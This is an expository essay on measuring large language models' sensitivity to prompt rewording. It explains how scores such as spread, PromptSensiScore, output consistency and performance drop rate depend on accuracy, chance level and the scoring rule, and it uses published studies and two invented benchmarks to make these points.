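# Making prompt-sensitivity scores comparable across datasets and prompt sets of different difficulty

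## What sensitivity scores measure and why raw scores cannot be compared

Prompt sensitivity is the degree to which a large language model's answers change when someone rewords or reformats the prompt without changing what it asks. A model that knows which planet is the largest should name that planet whether the instruction reads "choose the correct option" or "pick the right answer", and whether a colon or a dash follows the word "Question", but often it does not. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed only the formatting of prompts, such as separators, spacing, capital letters and the numbering of options. They found gaps of up to 76 percentage points in LLaMA-2-13B's accuracy between formats that mean the same thing.

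Sensitivity to prompt wording matters to anyone who ranks models by accuracy, because different wording might have produced a different ranking, and to anyone who builds a product on a model and cannot control how customers phrase things. To measure it, researchers take a dataset of questions, write several versions of the prompt, run the model on all of them and condense the differences into a score.

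A raw sensitivity score measures change across prompt versions, with no further adjustment. We cannot use it alone to tell whether a model is more sensitive on mathematics than on general knowledge, or whether this year's model is steadier on a harder benchmark than its predecessor was on an older one. The score also depends on the difficulty of the dataset, the number of questions and prompt versions, the rule for marking answers and how drastically the prompts were reworded. Similar concerns predate language models. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology*, reviewed 257 papers published between 1981 and 2024. Recurring complaints included that metric scores depend on the task and on the size and domain of the dataset.

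### From a table of right and wrong answers to a score

Most scores in use can be calculated starting from one table. Each row is an item, meaning a single question or task in the dataset, and each column is a prompt variant, meaning a single wording or format of the prompt. All the variants in a study form its prompt set. Each cell is 1 if the model answers that item correctly under that variant and 0 if it doesn't. (*Brittlebench* (2026), a framework for measuring how brittle models are on existing benchmarks, calls this table an item-by-perturbation matrix.) The average of a column is the model's accuracy under that variant. The average of a row, q, is the share of variants under which the model gets that item right. The average of the whole table is the mean accuracy, p.

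The simplest score is the spread, which is the accuracy under the best variant minus the accuracy under the worst. Sclar and colleagues defined it this way, and *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) uses the same difference, under a new name, across what it calls prompt wrappers. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) instead used the standard deviation of accuracy across variants, which takes every variant into account, not only the best and worst. Two tasks can have the same spread but different standard deviations. As Sclar and colleagues point out, tasks with the same spread may differ a great deal in how likely a randomly chosen format is to land near either extreme.

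Other scores are computed from the rows. *ProSA* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proposed the PromptSensiScore, or PSS. For each item, PSS averages the absolute difference in correctness over all pairs of variants (0 if both are right or both wrong, 1 otherwise). It then averages these values over the items. PSS is therefore the probability that two different variants, drawn at random from the prompt set, lead to different outcomes on a randomly chosen item.

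ProSA used 12 prompt variants, which make 66 pairs. If the model fails under one variant and succeeds under the other 11, then 11 of the 66 pairs disagree and the item scores 0.17. Three failures give 27 disagreeing pairs and a score of 0.41. The highest possible score is 0.55, when the model succeeds under six variants and fails under six, giving 36 disagreeing pairs. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (Liu and Chu, 2026), which reused ProSA's 12 prompt templates, describes PSS as ranging from 0 to 1, but that range holds only when there are two variants. With 12, a score of 0.3 indicates considerably more instability than a 0-to-1 range would suggest.

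Output consistency is stricter. Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, count an item as robust only if the model gives the same answer under every variant, and output consistency is the share of robust items. An item with one deviating answer therefore counts the same as an item with ten. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) treats output consistency as the traditional measure and checks a new metric against it.

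Unlike the other scores, output consistency compares the answers themselves rather than their correctness. If the right answer is A and a model picks B under half the variants and C under the rest, every answer is scored 0, so its PSS on that item is 0 even though its answer changed. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues note this when discussing score-based measures, and they separate items the model always gets right from items it always gets wrong, since constant failure need not mean stable behaviour.

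(Some studies also single out the original, unaltered wording, the clean prompt, and measure losses from there. The four scores above treat all variants as equals.)

Spread and standard deviation are dataset-level scores, while PSS and output consistency are item-level scores. Dataset-level scores can miss sensitivity because gains on some items cancel losses on others. Suppose a model gets item one right and item two wrong under one prompt variant, then item one wrong and item two right under another. Accuracy is 50% both times, so the spread is 0, but PSS is 1, its maximum. Zhuo and colleagues built ProSA around this objection to earlier work, which mostly looked at how a dataset's total score changed between templates. Spread cannot be positive when PSS is 0, because accuracy only changes if the outcome changes on some item. The accuracy gap between two variants is never larger than the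 share of items on which they disagree.

### The ceiling that accuracy imposes

On an item where a share q of the variants succeed, the variance of the zeros and ones in the row is q(1−q). This within-item variance is 0 when the model always succeeds or always fails, and it peaks at 0.25 when it succeeds half the time. PSS is the same quantity on another scale. With m variants, an item has qm successes and (1−q)m failures, and every pairing of a success with a failure is a disagreement, so the number of disagreeing pairs is q(1−q)m². Dividing by the m(m−1)/2 pairs there are in all gives

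PSS = (2m / (m−1)) × the average over items of q(1−q).

The factor in front is about 2.18 for 12 variants and 2.22 for ten.

Now look at what accuracy does to that average. The average of q(1−q) is the average of q, which is p, minus the average of q². An average of squares is never smaller than the square of the average, so the result can be at most p − p², that is, p(1−p). The shortfall even has a name:

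average of q(1−q) = p(1−p) − the variance of q between items.

A model reaches the ceiling only if every item has the same q, which would mean that no item is harder for it than any other. Real datasets mix easy and hard items, so scores on them stay below the ceiling, often far below. The ceiling also falls as accuracy rises, from 0.25 at 50% accuracy to 0.09 at 90% and 0.0099 at 99%, because a model that gets nearly everything right has very few failures that could depend on the wording.

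PSS has a tighter limit at high accuracy. With 12 variants, a failure on an item can disagree with at most 11 other entries in its row, so each failure adds at most 11/66, or one sixth, to the item's score. A model with mean accuracy p has an average of 12(1−p) failures per item, so its PSS cannot exceed 2(1−p). This limit holds at any accuracy, but it is the stricter of the two only above 11/12, or about 92%, where failures are few enough that they can be spread with at most one per item.

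Zhuo and colleagues generally regard a PSS below 0.1 as a sign of high prompt robustness, though they add that some uses, such as coding assistants, may need more. Because PSS cannot exceed 2(1−p), any model with a mean accuracy above 95% falls below this threshold, however much rewording the prompt affects it. For example, a model that answers every item correctly under 11 variants but only 45% of items under the twelfth has a mean accuracy of 95.4% and a PSS of 0.092. It counts as highly robust even though it fails more than half the items under one innocent-looking format. The spread, at 0.55, would reveal the problem. Spread and output consistency also have ceilings, but looser ones. With m variants, neither the spread nor the share of items with mixed results can exceed m(1−p), which is 0.60 for 12 variants and 95% accuracy.

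At the bottom of the scale, by symmetry, PSS cannot exceed 2p, so a model that gets under 5% of its answers right would also pass as robust. This is a floor effect, and something like it appears in actual results. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues reprint figures from ToRR, a benchmark of reasoning about tables, whose robustness measure is one minus the average gap between the best and the worst score on an item. On the FinQA dataset, Llama 3.1 8B has the highest robustness of 14 models, 0.63, with an accuracy of 4%. Gemini 1.5 Pro, the most accurate model at 47%, has a robustness of 0.59, though it is probably the more dependable choice for almost any use.

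ProSA tested eight models on four datasets. On the three easier ones (CommonsenseQA, the science questions of ARC-Challenge and the programming problems of HumanEval), PSS fell roughly linearly as mean accuracy rose. Zhuo and colleagues took this to mean that models can combine high performance with low sensitivity. Some of this pattern is probably arithmetic rather than model behaviour, since an upper limit of 2(1−p) on PSS also falls linearly with accuracy and reaches zero when accuracy is perfect.

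Differences in PSS can also reflect differences in behaviour. Zhuo and colleagues tested some proprietary models on HumanEval, where GPT-4o had a PSS of 0.15 at 80% accuracy, against 0.07 for Llama3-70B-Instruct at 71%. Both scores were well below the ceilings for those accuracies, which are about 0.35 and 0.45 with 12 variants, and the more accurate model was less stable. Llama3-70B tended to fail the problems that were hard for it under all 12 templates, while GPT-4o often solved such problems under some templates and not others. Zhuo and colleagues describe this as a choice between "unstable geniuses" and "stable mediocrities". Llama3-70B's lower PSS therefore comes partly from consistent failure, which few people have in mind when they ask for a robust model.

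### Other things that move the scores

Accuracy is the dependence with the cleanest mathematics. There are several more.

Raw scores depend partly on the chance level, the accuracy that guessing would give. A model that guesses afresh under every prompt variant has an expected PSS of 0.5 on yes-or-no questions and 0.375 on questions with four options. On open-ended mathematics problems, the same guessing is almost always wrong, so the PSS is close to 0. Chance agreement also distorts output consistency, and statisticians have long had ways to correct for it.

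The number of items matters mostly for the dataset-level scores. Suppose a model's results on a fifth of the items are coin flips, whatever the wording, and its results on the rest never change. With 100 items and ten variants, luck alone would produce a spread of about 0.07. With 1,000 items, the spread would be about 0.02 because the flips average out. A small benchmark therefore looks more sensitive than a large one of the same kind. PSS has the same expected value in both cases, though it is less precise with a small sample. Some change also appears when the same prompt is run again, so *Brittlebench* treats the within-item variability it observes as an upper bound on the effect of the perturbations.

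Spread and output consistency both depend on the number of variants, and adding variants can make a model look more sensitive but never less. A new variant can widen the range between the best and worst accuracy but cannot narrow it. Sclar and colleagues sampled ten formats per task for their main results and call the resulting spreads a lower bound. They estimate that going from ten formats to 20 would increase the spread by five points or more on about 17% of tasks. Output consistency can only fall as variants are added. If each variant independently has a 90% chance of success on an item, the chance that all of them succeed is 59% with five variants, 28% with 12 and 8% with 24. Hua and colleagues report the share of items with the same correctness under 12 templates, while Ashury-Tahan and colleagues report output consistency over 24 configurations, so their percentages are not directly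 comparable. PSS is an average over pairs, so it does not drift in this way as long as the added variants resemble the old ones.

The scoring rule can affect a sensitivity score more than the model's behavior does. Sclar and colleagues found a median spread of 7.5 points when they checked which of the valid options the model ranked as most probable. When they required the output to begin with the exact expected answer, the median rose to between 12 and 28 points, depending on the model. Hua and colleagues found that Gemma-2's accuracy on ARC-Challenge had a standard deviation of 0.28 across 12 templates when they scored the options by log-likelihood, but only 0.005 when another language model judged the answers. Much of a sensitivity score may therefore come from scoring errors.

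When a judge model grades open-ended answers, scores from different benchmarks may not be on the same scale. Zhuo and colleagues computed PSS for five models on two such benchmarks and got values between 0.013 and 0.036 on LC AlpacaEval 2.0 and between 0.249 and 0.266 on Arena Hard Auto. They warn that the two sets "cannot be directly compared", because each benchmark grades answers against those of a different reference model. Instead, they compared each set with the average difference in quality between the answers of Llama3-8B and Llama3-70B, which was 0.167 on AlpacaEval and 0.275 on Arena Hard. On AlpacaEval, rewording the prompt therefore changed the grade by roughly a tenth to a fifth as much as switching between those two models did, and on Arena Hard by nearly as much. This rudimentary adjustment gives better support than the raw scores do for their conclusion that the models are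 steadier on AlpacaEval, the simpler benchmark.

Finally, perturbation strength, or how far the variants depart from the original wording, can affect the score. Liu and Chu found that typing errors shifted the internal representation of a prompt in Qwen1.5-4B, a small open model, more than stray spaces and capitals did, and paraphrases shifted it least. A study that uses typing errors would probably report higher sensitivity than one that uses paraphrases, even for the same model.

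### Two invented benchmarks with identical scores

Suppose all of these side conditions are equal and only difficulty differs. We run the same model on two 100-item benchmarks, A and B, using the same ten prompt variants and the same scoring rule. On each benchmark, 20 items are unstable. The model gets them right under variants 1 to 5 and wrong under variants 6 to 10. Its results on the other 80 items never change. On A, which is easy for the model, 75 of those 80 are always right and 5 are always wrong. On B, 40 are always right and 40 are always wrong.

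| | Benchmark A | Benchmark B |
|---|---|---|
| Items always right | 75 | 40 |
| Items always wrong | 5 | 40 |
| Items right under variants 1–5 only | 20 | 20 |
| Accuracy under variants 1–5 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Accuracy under variants 6–10 | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| Mean accuracy | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Spread | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Standard deviation of accuracy | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| PSS | 0.111 | 0.111 |
| Items with the same result under all ten variants | 80% | 80% |

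An unstable item has 5 × 5 = 25 disagreeing pairs out of 45, or 0.556, and a fifth of the items are unstable, which gives the PSS. Output consistency is also 0.80 on both benchmarks if the model repeats the same wrong answer on the items it always gets wrong. If it switches between wrong answers on those items, output consistency could drop to 0.75 on A and 0.40 on B, while the other rows of the table stayed the same.

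In the example, all 20 unstable items succeed under variants 1 to 5, which makes those variants better prompts, but the items need not all succeed under the same variants. If ten succeeded under variants 1 to 5 and the other ten under variants 6 to 10, accuracy would be 0.85 on A and 0.50 on B under every variant. The spread would be zero on both, but PSS would still be 0.111.

The model is equally sensitive on A and B according to every raw score, and for some purposes that is the right answer. A reader who wonders how much a published accuracy would change under another wording needs a difference in percentage points, and the best and worst wordings are 20 points apart on both benchmarks.

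For a user who has already seen one answer, whether the model is more sensitive to rewording on A or on B depends on whether that answer was right. If two different variants are drawn at random, the chance that the first gets an item right and the second gets it wrong is half the PSS, or 0.056, on both benchmarks, and the chance of the reverse is the same. But right answers are more common on A. If the first answer was right, rewording the question makes it wrong about 6.5% of the time on A (0.056 divided by 0.85) and 11% of the time on B. If the first answer was wrong, rewording corrects it 37% of the time on A (0.056 divided by 0.15) and 11% of the time on B.

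A researcher might instead want to know how much wording matters compared with the differences between items. The within-item variance is 0.05 on both benchmarks, but the total variance of the zeros and ones, p(1−p), is 0.1275 on A and 0.25 on B. The same amount of instability is therefore a larger share of the total variance on A.

Probably the most common question, and the hardest, is whether the model reacts more strongly to wording on A than on B, with difficulty set aside. The table of right and wrong answers can't settle this without an assumption about how much an equally robust model would move at 85% accuracy and at 50%. If it would move by the same number of points, A and B are equal. If a rewording instead multiplies the odds of success by the same factor at any level of difficulty, the difference between 95% and 75% is a bigger shift than the difference between 60% and 40%. Which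 assumption is closer to the truth depends partly on how stability and accuracy are related in real models, which can be measured.

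## A study of six datasets in which robustness follows accuracy

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues studied this question in February 2026, with output consistency as their main measure. They ran nine open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on 100 items from each of six datasets. From highest to lowest average model accuracy, the datasets were IMDB (judging whether a film review is positive or negative, 97%), BoolQ (yes-or-no questions, 92%), MMLU (general knowledge, 76%), RewardBench (picking the better of two answers, 73%), MMLU-Pro (a harder MMLU with up to ten options, 61%) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions, 45%).

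Each model answered each item under 24 configurations, covering every combination of two phrasings, two or four solved examples in the prompt, three noise settings and two temperatures. (Temperature controls how much randomness goes into a model's choice of words.) The noise settings were no noise, spaces replaced by another character such as a tab, and a random string at the beginning and end of the prompt. An inconsistent answer could therefore come from the noise or from chance as well as from the rewording.

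Output consistency rose almost linearly with accuracy, which explained 92.4% of its variance. The slope was 1.05, so ten more points of accuracy went with about 10.5 more points of consistency. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues conclude that a model becomes robust on a task once it has mastered it, and that robustness depends mainly on competence at that task rather than on a general trait of the model.

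The cap that high accuracy places on PSS explains little of this result. With 24 configurations, a model at 97% accuracy could still have an output consistency as low as 28%, and below about 96% accuracy its consistency could be zero. The measure also contributes in another way, because two right answers to the same question always match, while two wrong answers may differ. If a model always answers some items correctly and gives inconsistent answers to all the others, its consistency equals its accuracy and the slope is exactly 1. The observed slope suggests that real models behave somewhat like this.

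### Models with the same accuracy and different consistency

About 87% of the variance in the published accuracy of each model on each dataset lies between the six datasets, and 13% lies between models on the same dataset. A strong overall correlation between accuracy and robustness is therefore mostly evidence that models are steadier on some datasets than others, such as IMDB compared with GPQA. It is much weaker evidence about which of two models is steadier on a single dataset such as BoolQ.

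On BoolQ, models with nearly equal accuracy can differ widely in robustness. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b are within a point of each other in accuracy, at about 94%, but their output consistency is 78% and 56% respectively. With 100 items, this 22-point gap is more than three times its standard error, so the choice of items probably doesn't explain it. Both models make roughly 1.4 errors per item over 24 configurations, but the smaller model spreads its errors over twice as many items. Users who ask each question once would see about the same error rate from both models, but the larger one is much better for those who need an item to stay correct across configurations.

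A similar result appears across prompts for a single model and task. *Stability-Aware Prompt Optimization for Clinical Data Abstraction* (2026) tested candidate prompts for Llama 3 70B on a task from MedAlign, a clinical dataset, and paraphrased each prompt three times. Prompts with similar accuracy differed greatly in how often paraphrasing changed the answer (the flip rate). Some of the most accurate prompts were unstable.

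Ashury-Tahan and colleagues offer further evidence that configurations matter little. In their analysis of variance, which divides the variation in correctness among its possible sources, none of the four settings accounted for more than about 0.5% of the variation on any dataset, and about 70% of the tests were not statistically significant. But this analysis measures only average effects, in which gains and losses on different items cancel, so the result is compatible with gpt-oss-20b giving mixed answers on 44% of BoolQ items.

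### The random baseline and unequal items

A model would show some consistency even if its successes were independent across configurations, so Ashury-Tahan and colleagues compare their results with a random baseline. If a model succeeds with probability p under each configuration, its baseline chance of succeeding under all 24 is p²⁴. At 95% accuracy this is 0.29, and at 94%, the accuracy of the two gpt-oss models on BoolQ, it is 0.23. Both models succeed under all 24 configurations far more often than that.

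However, a model can easily beat this baseline without being robust to wording. A model that always solves 95% of the items and always fails the rest has an output consistency of at least 0.95, or 1 if it also repeats its wrong answers. This model is stable, so a high score seems fair. A second model might always solve half the items and have a 90% chance of solving each of the others, drawn independently each time. Its accuracy is also 95%. Wording has no effect on it, but on half the dataset its results are stable only by chance. It still succeeds under all 24 configurations on 54% of the items, nearly double the baseline.

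The second model beats the baseline because its items differ in difficulty. If item i has its own success probability qᵢ and the draws are independent, the expected share of items with 24 successes is the average of qᵢ²⁴. This is higher than the baseline, p²⁴, where p is the average of qᵢ, unless every item has the same q. For a model to score below the baseline, its failures would have to be spread over the items more evenly than chance would spread them. The gap above the baseline therefore measures uneven item difficulty as well as robustness, and consistency on one dataset cannot separate the two.

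With ten variants, the baseline is 0.85¹⁰ = 0.197 on the invented benchmark A and 0.5¹⁰ = 0.001 on the invented benchmark B. The share of items with unchanging results is 80% on both, so the gap is 0.60 on A and 0.80 on B. By this standard the model is more robust on B, but much of the larger gap reflects B's division into 40 items the model always solves and 40 it always fails.

Another adjustment is to compare a model's consistency with the consistency the fitted line predicts for its accuracy. With a slope of 1.05, the line predicts consistency about 37 points lower on B than on A. The model's actual consistency is the same on both, so it again looks better on B. This comparison could be useful within the six datasets used to fit the line, but I would not extend it to benchmarks with other answer formats or prompt sets. The slope reflects everything that happened to change along with accuracy,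 including the number of answer options, so this adjustment attributes all of those effects to difficulty.

### When the least accurate model looks the most robust

To check their finding on other data, Ashury-Tahan and colleagues reprinted results from ToRR, the table-reasoning benchmark. *The Mighty ToRR* (Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues, 2025) had tested 14 models on ten datasets of 100 items or slightly fewer. It showed every table in seven text formats, either intact or with one of four changes such as shuffled rows, for 35 configurations in all.

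When results are averaged over all ten datasets, the more accurate models are usually more robust, with a correlation of 0.91 between accuracy and robustness across the 14 models. For the two datasets that the later study reprints, the correlation is 0.98 on WikiTableQuestions, where models score between 62% and 92%, and −0.11 on the financial questions of FinQA, where they score between 4% and 47%.

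The correlation on FinQA is negative because of Llama 3.1 8B, which has the lowest accuracy of the models but the highest robustness. Each FinQA answer is scored as right or wrong, so the gap between an item's best and worst score is either 0 or 1. The model's robustness of 0.63 therefore means that 63% of items had the same result under all 35 configurations. At most 4% of items can have been right every time, so at least 59% were wrong every time. Without this model, the correlation rises to 0.61.

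The other FinQA scores suggest that this result is not an outlier. Robustness falls from 0.63 at 4% accuracy to about 0.50 at 20% and 0.47 at 28%, then rises to 0.59 at 47%. Floor and ceiling effects would produce a curve of this shape. The p(1−p) ceiling would put the least stable point at 50% accuracy, but on FinQA it is nearer 30%, perhaps because the better models have more items that they always solve.

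An older study, *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022), found that harder tasks were less sensitive, the opposite of the relation in the six datasets. It used few-shot prompts, which put solved examples before the question. The prompts held 16 examples of a text-classification task, and the experimenters gave some of them false labels. They fitted a line to accuracy against the percentage of correct labels and called its slope the sensitivity. Over 17 datasets the slope averaged 0.309 in the main set-up, so accuracy rose by about 0.3 points for each extra percentage point of correct labels. The slope ranged from slightly negative to 0.815.

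The study measured difficulty as accuracy with correct labels minus accuracy from random guessing. On most of the datasets with slopes below 0.1, the models barely beat guessing. For example, GPT-NeoX, a model with 20 billion parameters, judged whether two medical questions mean the same thing with 49.3% accuracy when every label was false and 51.9% when every label was true. The model had learned nothing from the medical examples, so false labels could not lower its accuracy. On a dataset of financial news, switching from false to true labels raised its accuracy from 25% to 80%.

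False labels also change what a model learns from the prompt, so a capable model arguably should react to them. The study is therefore weak evidence about harmless rewording, but it clearly illustrates how a model can seem stable because it is bad at the task.

*Ground-Truth Labels Matter* also proposed a ratio for comparisons across tasks. It divides the accuracy gained from correct rather than random labels by the accuracy gained from correct examples rather than none. This adjustment can reverse a ranking. For GPT-NeoX, the raw slope is about 0.17 on the film-review dataset SST-2 and 0.03 on the medical questions, but the ratio is 0.24 on SST-2 and 0.34 on the medical questions. The ratio for the medical questions is hard to trust because its numerator is a difference of 0.8 points, which is smaller than the variation between repeated runs.

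### How the metric changes the relation

The choice of score can matter as much as the range of accuracy. In *SCORE*, Nalbandyan, Shahbazyan and Bakhturina (2025) tested nine models with ten ordinary prompts on MMLU-Pro, the AGIEval exam questions and the MATH competition problems. Their consistency rate, which is the share of pairs of answers to an item that match, rose with mean accuracy, but they saw no strong link between mean accuracy and the spread.

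Correlations calculated from the published tables show the contrast. The MATH rows exclude Qwen-2 72B, whose printed accuracy range does not contain its printed mean.

| Data | Mean scores | Measure | Correlation with mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiTableQuestions, 14 models | 62–92% | ToRR robustness | 0.98 |
| FinQA, 14 models | 4–47% | ToRR robustness | −0.11 |
| MATH, 8 models | 41–71% | Consistency rate | 0.99 |
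| MATH, same 8 models | 41–71% | Spread (higher means less stable) | 0.20 |

On MATH, the consistency rate measures nearly the same thing as accuracy. Llama-3 70B has 52% accuracy and 50% consistency on MATH, compared with 59% and 71% on MMLU-Pro. Wrong answers to open-ended problems seldom match, so almost all the matching pairs on MATH are pairs of right answers. Wrong answers match more often when the model chooses from a fixed list of options, as on MMLU-Pro.

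The two measures can also disagree about which dataset a model is more stable on. Mistral Large has almost the same accuracy on AGIEval (69%) and MATH (71%). Its spread is 9.4 points on AGIEval, even without one outlying prompt that lowered every model's accuracy, and 2.3 points on MATH, which makes it look much steadier on MATH. But its consistency rate is higher on AGIEval, at 74% against 70%.

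Consistency also depends on whether the experimenter varies the random seed or the prompt. When Nalbandyan and colleagues kept the prompt fixed and changed only the seed, Qwen-2 7B had a consistency rate of 92.5% on MMLU-Pro with an accuracy of only 45%, while Llama-3.1 405B had a consistency rate of 83.3% with an accuracy of 73%. Under the ten different prompts, Qwen-2 7B's consistency rate fell to 49.1% and Llama-3.1 405B's to 79.8%.

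The best support in *SCORE* for the idea that robustness follows accuracy comes from within one dataset, MATH, which sorts its problems into five levels of difficulty. With the prompt fixed, 85% of predictions were identical across random seeds at the easiest level and 29.6% at the hardest. For Llama-3.1 405B, accuracy and consistency fell and the range of accuracy widened as the problems got harder. The answer format and marking rule are the same at every level, so they can't explain the trend, though wrong answers to open-ended problems will still vary more as they become more common.

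Average quality and stability can also correlate partly because both are calculated from the same few scores. In *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026) had one model answer 12,000 instructions, each in 11 versions, and another grade the answers from 1 to 100. Instructions with higher mean grades tended to have lower standard deviations, with an R² of 0.70 and a slope of −1.08, which they call a scaling law. But if about half the versions of an instruction lose a similar number of points and the rest keep a high grade, the mean falls by about as much as the standard deviation rises. This gives a slope of about −1 whatever the cause of the losses. Some rewrites also added ambiguity or irrelevant background, so lower grades need not mean that the model mishandled an equivalent request.

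Results for the Llama-2-chat family show the opposite pattern. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites 2024 work by Cao and colleagues in which the standard deviation across prompts rose from 0.133 for the 7B model to 0.156 for the 70B model, even as mean performance improved. The 70B model scored 9.4% with its worst prompt and about 55% with its best. In that range, a better model has more successes to lose under a bad prompt, so it is not very surprising that the mean and standard deviation rose together.

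### Can accuracy stand in for robustness?

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues suggest that measuring robustness explicitly may deserve less emphasis, because robustness is likely to improve with performance. They also advise practitioners that models are already reliable on older, mastered tasks. This is a reasonable forecast for whole datasets. Someone who knows only that models score 97% on one classification task and 45% on another should expect steadier answers on the first. The paper's other robustness measures, including one based on the relative drop in performance, ranked the datasets in much the same way.

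The advice is weaker for anyone choosing between models, because candidates for the same job often have similar accuracy, and accuracy can't show which of two equally accurate models is steadier. The 22-point gap on BoolQ occurred at 94% accuracy, where a practitioner might well consider the task mastered. The study also covers only classification tasks with exact-match marking, so it doesn't show how far the trend extends to long answers or multi-step work. Xie and colleagues drew the opposite conclusion from a similar correlation and argue that evaluations should report sensitivity explicitly.

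Dropping robustness measurement would also save fewer model runs than it seems, because evaluators need several prompts anyway to rank models reliably. In the ToRR paper, Ashury-Tahan and colleagues repeatedly drew prompt configurations at random and checked how well the resulting model rankings agreed. Going from one configuration to ten raised Kendall's W, a measure of agreement between rankings that runs from 0 to 1, by more than 0.35 on average. Testing 50 items with two configurations gave about the same reliability as 100 items with one. An evaluator who uses several prompts can compute a sensitivity score from the same results, without running the models again.

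## Dividing the loss of accuracy by the clean score

A model with 20% accuracy can't lose more than 20 points to a bad prompt, while a model with 95% accuracy can lose almost five times as many. The usual correction is to express the loss as a share of the clean accuracy, meaning the accuracy under the original prompt. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *PromptRobust*, a benchmark first released as PromptBench, called this share the performance drop rate, or PDR:

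PDR = 1 − (score under the altered prompt / score under the clean prompt).

A PDR of 0 means no loss of accuracy, and a PDR of 1 means the model got no answers right with the altered prompt. A negative PDR means the model did better with the altered prompt.

Zhu and colleagues needed a common scale because their 13 datasets had different scoring rules, including accuracy for classification and BLEU, a measure of word overlap, for translation. A loss in BLEU can't be compared directly with a loss in accuracy, and the models' clean BLEU scores were between 0.18 and 0.34. Dividing each loss by the clean score puts them on the same scale and gives the performance drop rate (PDR). An attack that swaps words for similar ones had an average PDR of 0.33, while one that appends phrases such as "and true is true" had an average PDR of 0.11.

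PDR is still in use, often under other names. In *AgentPerturb*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on APEX-Agents and Toolathlon, two benchmarks for AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with software tools. Their perturbations went well beyond rewording by removing, adding or falsifying information. Only APEX-Agents gives partial credit, so they compare results between the two benchmarks only by relative loss. They argue that dividing by the clean score also keeps weak models from appearing robust "simply because they have less to lose".

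*Brittlebench* reports losses in points, without dividing them by the clean score. It found the largest losses for GPT-5 in its minimal thinking mode, which also had high clean accuracy. A model that starts with a high score has more points to lose, and PDR is meant to remove this effect.

### Counting right answers or counting errors

On the invented benchmarks A and B, let variant 1 be the clean prompt and variant 6 the altered one.

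| | Benchmark A | Benchmark B |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Accuracy under the altered prompt | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| Loss in points | 20 | 20 |
| PDR | 21% | 33% |
| Loss as a share of accuracy above a 25% chance level | 29% | 57% |
| Errors under the altered prompt, divided by clean errors | 5.0 | 1.5 |

The raw scores were equal, but PDR makes the model look more sensitive on B. Measuring the relative growth in errors instead makes it look more sensitive on A, where errors grow fivefold, from 5% to 25%, while on B they grow by half, from 40% to 60%. We can't tell from the table of right and wrong answers whether to divide by the success rate or the error rate.

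Dividing by the clean score can change which dataset appears more affected, even in published comparisons. In *AgentPerturb*, the average score fell from 70.3 to 55.0 on APEX-Agents and from 25.0 to 18.4 on Toolathlon. Xu and colleagues conclude that Toolathlon is affected more, because the relative loss is 26.4% there and 21.8% on APEX-Agents. But APEX-Agents lost more than twice as many points. Its shortfall from a perfect score also grew by about 52%, compared with about 9% on Toolathlon.

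The choice can change a paper's main conclusion. In *Beyond the Bidirectional Promise*, Yadav, Patro and Agneeswaran (2026) compared diffusion language models, which fill in a masked answer step by step, with ordinary models that write from left to right. They tested two pairs of models on three datasets with typing errors and other noise, and used PDR, which they call the Robustness Degradation Index. The diffusion model had the lower PDR on all three datasets in one pair and on none in the other, so they concluded that robustness depends on a model's particular weights, not its architecture. But in their published mean accuracies, the diffusion model lost fewer points in all six comparisons, and its errors grew by a smaller factor in five.

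Much of this disagreement comes from differences in clean accuracy. On the GSM8K mathematics problems, the accuracy of the diffusion model Dream-7B fell from 19% to 12%, and that of Qwen2.5-7B fell from 82.5% to 57%. Qwen2.5 lost a smaller share of its right answers, but its errors more than doubled while Dream's grew by 9%. Yadav and colleagues write that dividing by clean accuracy keeps such differences from skewing the comparison. I think this claim is less sound than their advice to read the index alongside absolute accuracy.

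Medical statisticians have the same problem with relative risks. The physician and biostatistician Mindel Sheps asked in 1958 whether to count the living or the dead, because the ratio of survival rates and the ratio of death rates can lead to different predictions for patients with different baseline risks. Huitfeldt (2022), in *Mindel C. Sheps*, points out that some of those predictions are impossible. If B's errors grew fivefold, as A's did, its error rate would rise from 40% to 200%.

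Sheps proposed counting the living when a treatment raises the risk and the dead when it lowers the risk. For a rewording that lowers accuracy, the equivalent is to compare right answers, as PDR does. In *Shall we count the living or the dead?*, Huitfeldt, Fox and colleagues (2021) work out when the resulting ratio stays the same between groups. For prompts, the rewording must never turn a wrong answer into a right one, whatever makes an item vulnerable to the rewording must be independent of whatever makes the model fail it anyway, and the share of vulnerable items must be the same in both groups. PDR then estimates that share.

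### When harm is proportional to the clean score

PDR therefore makes two datasets comparable if a model that is equally robust on both would lose the same fraction of its right answers on each. This assumption is reasonable when the altered prompt causes failures that have little to do with the question. Suppose a new format makes 10% of a model's answers unreadable to the marking program, regardless of the question. Accuracy would fall from 90% to 81% on an easy dataset and from 50% to 45% on a hard one, and PDR would be 10% on both.

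In some results, the loss of accuracy is roughly proportional to the clean score. In *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026), giving CodeGen, an older code-writing model, more attempts at each problem raised its scores on both clean and altered prompts, but the ratio between the two scores stayed similar. In *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications* (2026), one type of perturbation lowered Mistral-7B's accuracy by 10, 11 and 16 points on three datasets where its clean accuracy was 54%, 50% and 69%. The relative losses were 19%, 22% and 23%, which are closer together than the losses in points, but three datasets are not much evidence.

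Harm is less likely to be proportional to accuracy when a rewording mainly affects items that the model only just gets right. A hard dataset probably has more of these among its solved items, so the same small disturbance would make a larger fraction of the right answers wrong. *SCORE* (Nalbandyan et al.) found that the range of Llama-3.1 405B's accuracy across prompts widened as the MATH problems got harder and accuracy fell. If harm were proportional to accuracy, the range should have narrowed. The model may really be less robust on harder problems, but PDR was supposed to be a way to test whether it is.

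### Subtracting the chance level

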